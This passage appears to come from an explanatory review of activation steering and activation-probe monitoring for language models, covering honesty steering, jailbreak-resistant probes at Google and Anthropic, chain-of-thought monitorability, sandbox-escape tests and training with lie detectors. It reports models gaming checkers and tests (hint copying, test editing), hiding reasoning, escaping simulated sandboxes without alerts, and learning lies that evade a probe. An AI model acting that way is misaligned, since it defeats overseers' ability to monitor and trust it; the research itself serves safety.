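A later steering method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), narrowed the gap with prompting and outperformed it under attack. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier steering vectors were trained only to imitate the desired answers, whereas chat models are also trained on preferences. RePS uses 72 pairs of answers per concept, each with one answer that contains the concept and one that doesn't. Training makes the model favour the answer with the concept when the vector is added, and the answer without it when the vector's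 direction is removed.

| Steering score | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |

The tests on the two Gemma-3 models used longer answers and a different set of concepts, so scores are comparable only within a column. The vector beat prompting only on the smallest model, and only at one of the two layers. Prompting was also better at keeping a concept out of answers, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B compared with 1.031 for the vector.

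The order reversed when users tried to get around the restriction, and steering did better than prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 20 rules that a program could check, with users explicitly telling the model to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma-3-12B, the best prompt scored 0.427 and the RePS vector 0.870. On Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 0.275 and 0.734. A user's instruction can't cancel a vector as directly as it can override a prompt. The prompts probably failed more often on the larger model because it is better at following instructions, including instructions to ignore earlier ones.

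In a second attack, the user filled the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. Here the vector did much better than a rule placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. When the rule came after the message, though, the model was prone to revealing it.

This is evidence that steering can improve robustness to unusual inputs more than a well-written prompt does, but control is weaker when nobody is attacking. The rules were also about simple features of the text, which a program can check far more easily than honesty.

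### Why some steering vectors fail or reverse

Contrastive activation addition adds a difference-of-means vector to a model's activations. It became well known through work on Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 Meta model already trained with RLHF, where it worked on average for many behaviours in multiple-choice tests. Later studies found many failures that were not visible in the averages. Some behaviours hardly responded, and even where the average effect was good, the vector pushed some answers the wrong way.

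Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering vectors are unreliable, using 36 datasets on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours a vector could steer reliably.

One is whether the contrasting pairs' activation differences point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which points the same way, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. Most of what distinguishes the examples in each pair has cancelled out, so the average represents neither pair well.

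The other property is how well the vector separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If the two groups overlap along the vector's direction, moving an activation in that direction may not switch the model from one kind of behaviour to the other.

Braun also built vectors from seven styles of training prompt. They pointed in clearly different directions, yet performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to help with behaviours that are hard to steer. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. This would fit Zhang's multiple-choice experiments, in which a fixed direction sometimes moved the output away from its target.

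These results concern reliability on ordinary questions, and they don't show whether a prompt would have been more dependable. But they give engineers an easy way to tell when a fixed vector is a poor safeguard, which is when the differences between training pairs point in many directions.

### Steering longer texts

Multiple-choice tests can also hide the damage steering does to a model's writing, because the model only has to pick a letter. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, therefore steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They made difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, using 100 pairs of texts for each vector.

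Steering controlled every property tested except toxicity. The smallest Llama model's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08, where zero is neutral. A prompt asking for a positive tone raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting worked about as well as steering.

At steering strengths above about 2, models first invented facts that suited the requested tone, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then started repeating words. Larger models could be steered more strongly before quality dropped. Prompting had almost no effect on quality, so it was the better choice when moderate control was enough.

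Combining steering with a matching prompt was the best compromise. With the prompt, Gemma-3-12B needed a steering strength of only 0.5 to shift sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 did alone. Strong steering still damaged the text, even with the prompt. Braun and colleagues also tried switching steering off for tokens that were already far enough along the steering direction. This reduced the damage but weakened the control.

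Difference of means did much better here than on AxBench. One likely reason is that tone and reading level are properties of a whole text, whereas AxBench tests steering toward specific and often odd content. The training examples also differed. Braun and colleagues used pairs that were alike except for the target property, while AxBench reused the same negative examples for many concepts.

Steering alone produced toxic summaries only at strengths that reduced the text to repeated abusive words, probably because safety training resisted it. But in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, steering combined with a prompt made the summaries much more toxic at moderate strengths. Safety training that withstands steering and prompting separately may therefore not withstand tampering that combines them.

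### Restoring honesty under a malicious prompt

The strongest evidence for steering as a safeguard comes from tests that begin with a model already misbehaving. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B a system prompt describing a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asked about the mistake. The honest version of the prompt ended with an instruction to report truthfully, and the malicious version ended with an instruction to deflect. The two versions were otherwise identical.

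They built an honesty direction from 50 such scenarios and tested it on 112 others. A second threat told the model to be cold towards people in distress, and a third told it to insult the people whom users mentioned. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100:

| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Llama, non-toxicity | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion | Qwen, non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
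| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 89 | 94 | 83 | 92 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 20 | 31 | 20 | 21 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed addition | 75 | 78 | 85 | 80 | 71 | 86 |
| Malicious prompt, target projection | 77 | 75 | 83 | 66 | 77 | 92 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror projection | 62 | 71 | 79 | 54 | 78 | 93 |

All three methods undid much of the damage, so steering improved robustness to this kind of unusual input. Honesty was the hardest to restore. The mirror rule recovered 55% of the lost honesty in Llama and 37% in Qwen. Herbster and colleagues chose the layers and strengths from the same sweep that produced these scores, so new scenarios might give slightly lower scores.

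Steering never matched the good prompt on honesty, so an operator who controls the system prompt is better off writing a good one. Steering becomes useful when somebody else controls part of the prompt, but the experiments didn't include the obvious alternative, a second instruction telling the model to ignore any order to deceive. The results of Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest such an instruction would be fragile, though they tested different rules on different models.

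Much of the effect came from steering the model while it read the prompt. With the target rule, Llama's honesty score was 77 when steering covered every token but 42 when it covered only the answer. Steering probably weakened the malicious instruction before the model began to write. If so, steering would be less useful against dishonesty that starts partway through an answer.

Honesty steering also reduced general ability. On a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, unsteered Llama scored 82.2%. Steering lowered this by about 13 points with fixed addition, 16 with the target rule and 3 with the mirror rule. In Llama, the methods that restored the most honesty also lowered the score the most. Qwen did not show this trade-off with the target rule, which lowered its score by less than one point.

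Fixed addition looked worst on the toxicity threat. At the strength that restored Llama's non-toxicity score to 85, a judge comparing answers to ordinary requests preferred the steered model's over the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. With the other two rules, the figure stayed close to 50%, which would mean no loss in quality. Steering did not noticeably slow generation, which took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without it.

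### Does an honesty direction work elsewhere?

A direction built from one type of malicious prompt might work only against that type, so Herbster and colleagues tested the same honesty direction on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule and to 75.5% with the mirror rule. Qwen's rose from 63.2% to 78.4% and 76.0%, respectively.

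Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in Among Us, a game where impostors win by deceiving the other players. The honest side's share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The researchers attribute this to the impostors being more honest rather than playing worse, but the target rule had also lowered Llama's general knowledge score by 16 points, so the 80% is the safer estimate of the effect of honesty.

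Another test changed the model's weights instead of its prompt. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice made it misbehave on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment), raising the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering along the original model's honesty direction reduced that share to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule. It also raised honesty on MASK from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, above the 56.3% measured before fine-tuning. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, but restoring honesty removed only about half of the misaligned answers.

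Engineers can add a steering vector to a model that is already in use, and can apparently take the vector from an earlier version that they trust. This is an advantage over circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that retrains a model to divert the activations behind harmful output. Herbster and colleagues point out that such defences require retraining before the threat appears.

Steering can help people find bad behaviour as well as suppress it. In AuditBench, an AI investigator examines a model that has a hidden behaviour and has learned not to admit it. Without steering, the investigator found the behaviour in 42 to 44% of cases. An older honesty-steering tool didn't help, but the new direction and rules raised the success rate to between 83 and 91%.

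### Side effects on other behaviour

General ability tests can miss changes in how a model treats people. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods and measured the results on 18 datasets. They tried to reduce bias, to reduce made-up claims, and to suppress refusals of harmful requests. For each attempt, they calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved and how much everything else changed:

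effectiveness = average of (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

entanglement = √(average of (new score − old score)² over all other behaviours)

Steering that raises a score from 80% to 90% closes half of the remaining gap to 100%, so its effectiveness is 50%. If three other scores change by +3, −4 and 0 points, the entanglement is 2.9 points. Because the changes are squared, entanglement counts unintended improvements as well as harm.

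Removing safeguards was easier than adding them. The two best methods were more than 50% effective at suppressing refusals in Llama and Qwen. No method reached 20% on bias, where the models already scored well, and results on made-up claims were inconsistent. Siu and colleagues did not include strengthening refusal in the benchmark, though it is perhaps the behaviour developers would most like to reinforce, because earlier work had found that adding a refusal vector makes models refuse everything.

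Testing only reasoning would have missed steering's side effects on other behaviours. Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2%, but social behaviours such as flattering users or prolonging conversations changed much more, with a 76% deterioration in the worst case. Steering models away from made-up claims also shifted one model's agreement with political statements 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left.

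These side effects appeared even though Siu and colleagues discarded settings that changed predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. That limit is a hundred times looser than Zhang's. Without Siu's limit, steering was more effective on refusal and made-up claims, but entanglement often more than doubled.

Applying steering only to prompts whose activations resembled a reference vector usually gave a better balance. It failed on bias because the test questions were too similar to ordinary requests for the condition to separate them. Conditionally steering Llama against claims that contradicted the supplied text also made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests. So steering that makes a model more accurate can make it less robust to unusual inputs.

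The benchmark compares steering methods with one another and with the unsteered model, so it doesn't show whether prompting would have had milder side effects. Its models are also small. The pattern was much the same in Qwen models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range.

### Keeping a model in character

A more general approach is to keep a model close to its normal behaviour instead of steering it towards one virtue. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B answer questions while playing up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted each model's average activation when it fully played a character from its average activation when it answered as usual, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis.

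Ordinary conversations can move a model along this axis. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions about the model's own nature. The latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position, so a single message may be enough to move it.

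After Qwen had played a character for one turn, it was more likely to answer a harmful question if its activations were further from the assistant end. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52 across the tests, and distance alone doesn't measure harm. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant end, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

Lu and colleagues then developed activation capping, which despite its name sets a minimum. If a token's projection on the axis falls below a threshold, the method raises it to that threshold. This is target-projection steering with the target equal to the threshold, so it avoids the jump that a higher target creates. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

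The test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It clearly made the models more robust to unusual inputs, but it is not a complete defence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35%.

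Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so capping would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They compared it only with the uncapped model, and a prompt telling the model to stay in character might have worked equally well. But capping also helped in longer conversations that had gone wrong without an attack. In one, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this harm.

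The original threshold came from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) found the axis in Qwen3-32B separately for each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web.

Yoo and colleagues tested steering in nine languages, combining harmful requests with an instruction to play a harmful character. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis cut the share of responses giving clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%, although this figure doesn't measure the effect on ordinary answers. Each language's own axis worked slightly better than the English one, but the two gave similar results at high steering strengths.

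The model's average default state lay above the threshold only in English, so capping in the other 30 languages would alter activations even when the model was behaving normally. The change would generally be larger in languages with less web text. An engineer might reuse the English direction, but would have to measure a new threshold for each language.

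## What does a monitor of activations add once a model is in use?

A monitor avoids the side effects of steering. Its main drawbacks are the computing power it uses, missed cases and false alarms. Developers run monitors alongside safety-trained models because safety training does not stop every determined user. Most of the evidence therefore concerns robustness to unusual inputs.

### Running a probe beside a model

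The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the added computation for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. A linear probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

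A probe can score a prompt before the model answers, or score each token as the model writes. Scoring each token lets the operator stop an answer halfway, but one odd token shouldn't be enough to stop it. Anthropic's probe therefore uses a running average:

average now = α × score now + (1 − α) × previous average

Suppose α is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5, and the average starts at zero. A single token with a score of 4 raises the average to 2, which then falls to 1 and 0.5 if the next two tokens score 0. Two tokens in a row with a score of 4 raise the average to 3, which is above the threshold.

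### A million exchanges

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The one they selected for further tests caught 91.4% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. If those rates held for a million exchanges, of which one in a thousand was harmful, the result would be:

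| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 914 | 86 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 6,993 | 992,007 | 999,000 |

Of the 7,907 flags, 914 (11.6%) would be correct. Catching every harmful exchange would raise that share only to 12.5%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.07% would raise it to 57%. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when choosing thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

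A second check that uses more compute can remove most of the false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier, caught the same share of short attacks as the probe and wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts. It would need to recheck only the 7,907 exchanges the probe flagged, which are fewer than 1% of the total. If its errors were independent of the probe's, 836 harmful exchanges and 21 harmless ones would remain flagged. In practice, a harmless prompt that one detector wrongly flags is more likely to be flagged by the other, so more false alarms would remain.

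### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues used a slightly different arrangement with two thresholds. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and the language model classifies the rest. One combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and the best results came from sending Flash about 8% of prompts. The margins of error were wide, so the ranking is uncertain. The probe alone was more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model and made only slightly more errors overall than Flash.

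The overall figures hide large differences between kinds of prompt:

| | Selected probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
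| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Using the highest single-token score can produce false alarms, and one probe that did this flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on shorter prompts, because including long ones took 22 times as much compute.

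Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories remained a serious weakness. The selected probe missed twice as many of them as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes also process only prompts, so they would not detect a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request. The work informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets rather than users' traffic.

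### Probes for Claude

Anthropic's system covers both prompts and answers. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe watches every exchange and sends doubtful ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

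If the probe scores an exchange at 2 and the classifier scores it at −4, the combined score is −0.7, so the classifier's score can outweigh a moderate warning from the probe.

For a month from 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic in shadow mode, meaning that it scored exchanges without intervening. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. The refusal rate alone doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system would have missed or how many refusals would have been false alarms. If one exchange in a thousand were harmful, 500 refusals could stop at most half of the harmful exchanges. Requests for help with such weapons are probably much rarer, in which case many of the 500 could be false alarms.

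Paid testers also tried to break this system and three earlier ones that used only text classifiers. They looked for a single strategy that would get a model to answer eight dangerous questions. A strategy counted as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Refusals in real traffic | Serious breaches found |
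|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe-based system clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it protects better is weaker. At the third system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, so finding only one doesn't show an improvement. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Still, 1,736 hours of testing produced no strategy that worked on all eight questions, and the probe-based system wasn't much worse than systems that used many times more compute.

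### When text is enough

One reason to use a probe is that it takes little compute. A stronger reason would be that activations contain evidence a reader of the text would miss, but in some settings they add nothing to what the text already shows.

In July 2026, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic. The answer checker was deliberately designed to also accept the result of ignoring every minus sign. The model never found this flaw by itself, so the researcher put that wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added an example of copying such a hint, and made the sums harder. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

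A linear probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998. Checking whether the answer matched the hint was 100% accurate without access to activations, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe also couldn't give an early warning. At the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, it scored 0.565, close to guessing.

The researcher then changed the checker to require written steps, hoping that the model would disguise the copied answer with fake working. Instead, the model worked out the answer, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and this model almost never produced fake working to disguise a copied answer. These were single runs of a tiny model, so they don't show that larger models would behave the same way.

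### HackTrace

Programming gives a model more ways to cheat. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. In some attempts the model could edit the tests as well as its solution, while in others it could cheat only within the solution, for instance by printing the expected outputs. The prompts allowed shortcuts because only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts with a neutral prompt contained one.

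GPT-5.4 labelled most of the attempts after reading the files and test results, and a fixed rule labelled the rest. The detectors then had to rank shortcuts above honest attempts at the same problem, so that recognising problems that were easy to cheat on would not help:

| Detector | AUROC, all | Tests editable | Tests read-only | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features of the code's structure | 0.816 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.4 ms |
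| The same plus 7 features of values in the code | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to read the files | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 ms |
| Activation probe | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 ms |
| Probes plus all 22 file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 ms |

Simple checks of the files did about as well overall as the activation probe, and slightly better when the model could edit the tests. But someone had to know what to check for. The first 15 features were useless for read-only tests, and the checks worked there only after the researchers added features for copied inputs and outputs. The combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts with a false positive rate of 1%. If shortcuts occurred in 0.9% of attempts, about 47% of its flags would be correct.

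The probe has the advantage that it can give a score before the file is finished. Three-quarters of the way through the model's last turn, the probe's AUROC was already 0.949. An operator could stop some shortcuts before the model ran the code.

It also matters whether the labels cover failed attempts. If an agent deletes one failing test and another still fails, the shortcut didn't work, but the operator would still want to know about it. When Jiang and colleagues trained the probe only on successful shortcuts, its AUROC for detecting all attempts with editable tests fell from 0.981 to 0.650.

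HackTrace shows that a probe can reproduce much of GPT-5.4's judgement with far less compute. It cannot show that activations reveal cheating that no reader could find, since GPT-5.4 identified the shortcuts from the files. A probe may also keep working when a simpler text check fails. When Jiang and colleagues used a word-frequency classifier as a penalty in training, Qwen learned to write shortcuts with few comments, and the classifier missed 339 of 344. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96% of them. But the cheating remained visible in the code, and a penalty based on the 22 file features did not lead to the same evasion.

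Probes can also be less accurate on behavior or problems that they weren't developed on. The HackTrace probes detected test tampering with an AUROC of only 0.76 to 0.82 when their training data had no examples of it. On a different set of programming problems, the probe that had done best in development scored 0.634, while another version scored 0.917. An operator would have to retest a probe before relying on it in a new setting.

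### When the text leaves something out

A classifier that reads text can miss harm if it is given too little of the conversation. Attackers got Claude to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so a classifier that read only the answer missed the harm. Reading the prompt and answer together makes this trick much easier to catch and doesn't require access to activations. A probe gets the same context automatically, because the activations depend on everything earlier in the conversation.

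Activations seem to add something beyond context. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the small text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The activations may contain information that is hard to recover from the text. Model size could also explain the result, because the probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers were smaller models. A text classifier as large as Sonnet might have caught the same attacks.

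Monitoring activations is more clearly useful when the same text can have different causes. A reader can tell that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model has the fact wrong or is just agreeing with the user. The signal that Pandey found in sycophantic models could help distinguish the two. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.6 reported a rigged calculator's answer, nothing in the text showed that the model had worked out a different one.

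### Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

Many current monitors are language models that read another model's actions and written reasoning (its chain of thought). These monitors work best when the monitored model has to write down the steps that matter and can't easily leave out incriminating ones. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained.

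*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, found that by December many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

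Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because these tests measured what models can do on request, they don't show how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

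More training alone is unlikely to make written reasoning easier to monitor. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models do more reasoning without writing it down as their initial training improves. Some changes in architecture have the same effect, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. Unwritten reasoning and control over writing are both imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

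These findings add to Lindsey's case for deploying activation monitors. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Computation that a model doesn't write down still takes place in its activations, so it makes sense to monitor them.

That doesn't guarantee that a probe will find it. AISI's sandbox result concerns a monitor that read only actions, so it doesn't measure how well a probe would have done. The labels for training probes often come from people or models reading text, as they did in HackTrace. If the text becomes less informative, reliable labels for hidden misbehaviour will be harder to get. Researchers can create examples deliberately, for instance by instructing a model to deceive, but a probe trained on those examples may miss deception that arises without instruction.

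### Acting on a flag

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. A monitor's score has no effect unless it triggers a response like these. For example, when Anthropic ran a probe in shadow mode for a month, users got the same answers as they would have without it.

Each way of responding to a flag has a drawback. In the million-exchange example, refusing every request flagged by the Gemini probe would stop 914 harmful exchanges but also block 6,993 harmless ones. Having people review the flags at five minutes each would take about 660 hours, and the users would have their answers before the review was finished. A probe that scores every token can stop an answer partway through, but the user may already have read the harmful part.

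Attackers can also try again with new wording. If each attempt had an independent 8.6% chance of getting past the probe, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. An operator who counts flags by account, rather than only blocking individual exchanges, could suspend the user after the first few flags.

Blocking an answer, like steering, doesn't correct what the model learned in training, so the same prompt can produce the same harmful answer again. To correct that, developers would have to use the monitor's flags to change the training data, labels or reward.

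## Can internal monitors improve the human feedback a model is trained on?

A monitor can help with flawed human labels if developers use it before the model is trained on those labels. Experts make fewer labelling mistakes than ordinary raters, but having them check every answer would cost too much. A probe could pick out the answers that most need expert review.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this idea at the research organisation FAR.AI in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They call it Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD).

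### How SOLiD works

SOLiD assumes that ordinary labellers can't recognise a plausible lie and tend to prefer it to the truth, while experts recognise lies and reject them. It has four steps:

1. Experts label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developers train a linear probe on the model's activations for those answers.
2. The probe scores every answer in a much larger set and flags those above a threshold.
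3. Experts judge the flagged answers, and ordinary labellers judge the rest.
4. The developers train on the resulting preferences as usual, either with a reward model and GRPO or with DPO.

The probe affects training only through the labels. Nobody subtracts its score from a reward.

Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with fixed rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | 2 |
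| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 |

The Bradley–Terry formula converts these rewards into choice probabilities. A missed lie, whose reward is 1 higher than the truth's, is chosen over the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie, whose reward is 2 lower, is chosen 12% of the time.

Their paper gives 5% for the flagged lie, but a later study with the same rewards gives 12%. The 5% is probably a slip, since it would fit a reward gap of 3, which is the gap between a flagged lie and a missed one.

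If the probe catches 70% of lies, a lie wins 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 73% = 30% of comparisons with the truth, so honesty earns more reward on average. But a missed lie still usually beats the truth, so the highest reward goes to a model that tells only lies the probe misses. As Cundy and Gleave point out, SOLiD doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Whether the model learns to lie this way depends on whether training finds the lies the probe misses.

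### Honest and dishonest results

To find out, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples written by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models. Each example has a system prompt containing several facts, at least one of them embarrassing, followed by a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance director asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The deceptive answer is no. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the facts in the prompt.

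The study used 5% of the examples to train the probe and set its threshold, 5% for the final test and 90% for preference training. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe read one activation per answer, from the middle layer at the last token, and separated lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.993. Moving the threshold made the same probe catch more or fewer lies, so the study could test how this affected the trained model.

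| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies told by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, the model lied on 22% of the test questions, often because the prompt said that outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. SOLiD could therefore make the model either more honest or much less honest than it was before training.

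With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the probe caught less than about 70% of lies. The trained model then lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the probe missed nearly all of those lies at the threshold used for labelling. Many still scored well above typical truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the probe got worse, and stayed below 25% for realistic detection rates.

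### Why sampling from the model matters

With a probe that catches 57% of lies, the simulated labellers prefer the lie in only 38% of comparisons, yet the model trained with GRPO lied 93% of the time. A model that copied the labellers' average preference would lie far less. GRPO led to more lying because it samples new answers and reinforces the ones that score highest.

Suppose the reward model has learned the simulated rewards exactly. If four rollouts consist of a lie that the probe would flag and three truthful answers, their rewards are −1, 1, 1 and 1. GRPO gives the lie an advantage of −1.73 and each truthful answer +0.58, so the model becomes more honest. If one of the truthful answers is instead a lie that the probe would miss, the rewards are −1, 1, 1 and 2, and the advantages are −1.61, +0.23, +0.23 and +1.15. The missed lie is reinforced five times as strongly as each truthful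 answer. The model then produces more such lies, so later groups contain more of them to reinforce.

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers that other models wrote. It can raise the probability of the missed lies in that set, but the model never generates new ones during training and learns which score well. Cundy and Gleave think this is the main reason for the difference. The explanation is plausible, although they didn't test it by running DPO on answers sampled from the model in training. DPO also usually gives slightly worse results than methods that sample, so choosing it for safety could reduce quality somewhat. DolusChat can't be used to measure that loss because it doesn't rate how helpful an answer is.

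The KL penalty also limits this search. A missed lie gets a reward 1 higher than the truth, so by the formula from the Sydney example, training multiplies its odds relative to the truth by e^(1/β) at the optimum. At Cundy and Gleave's usual β of 0.1, this factor is e^10, or about 22,000. At a β of 0.05, it is e^20, or about 485 million, so even a kind of lie that the reference model almost never tells could become common.

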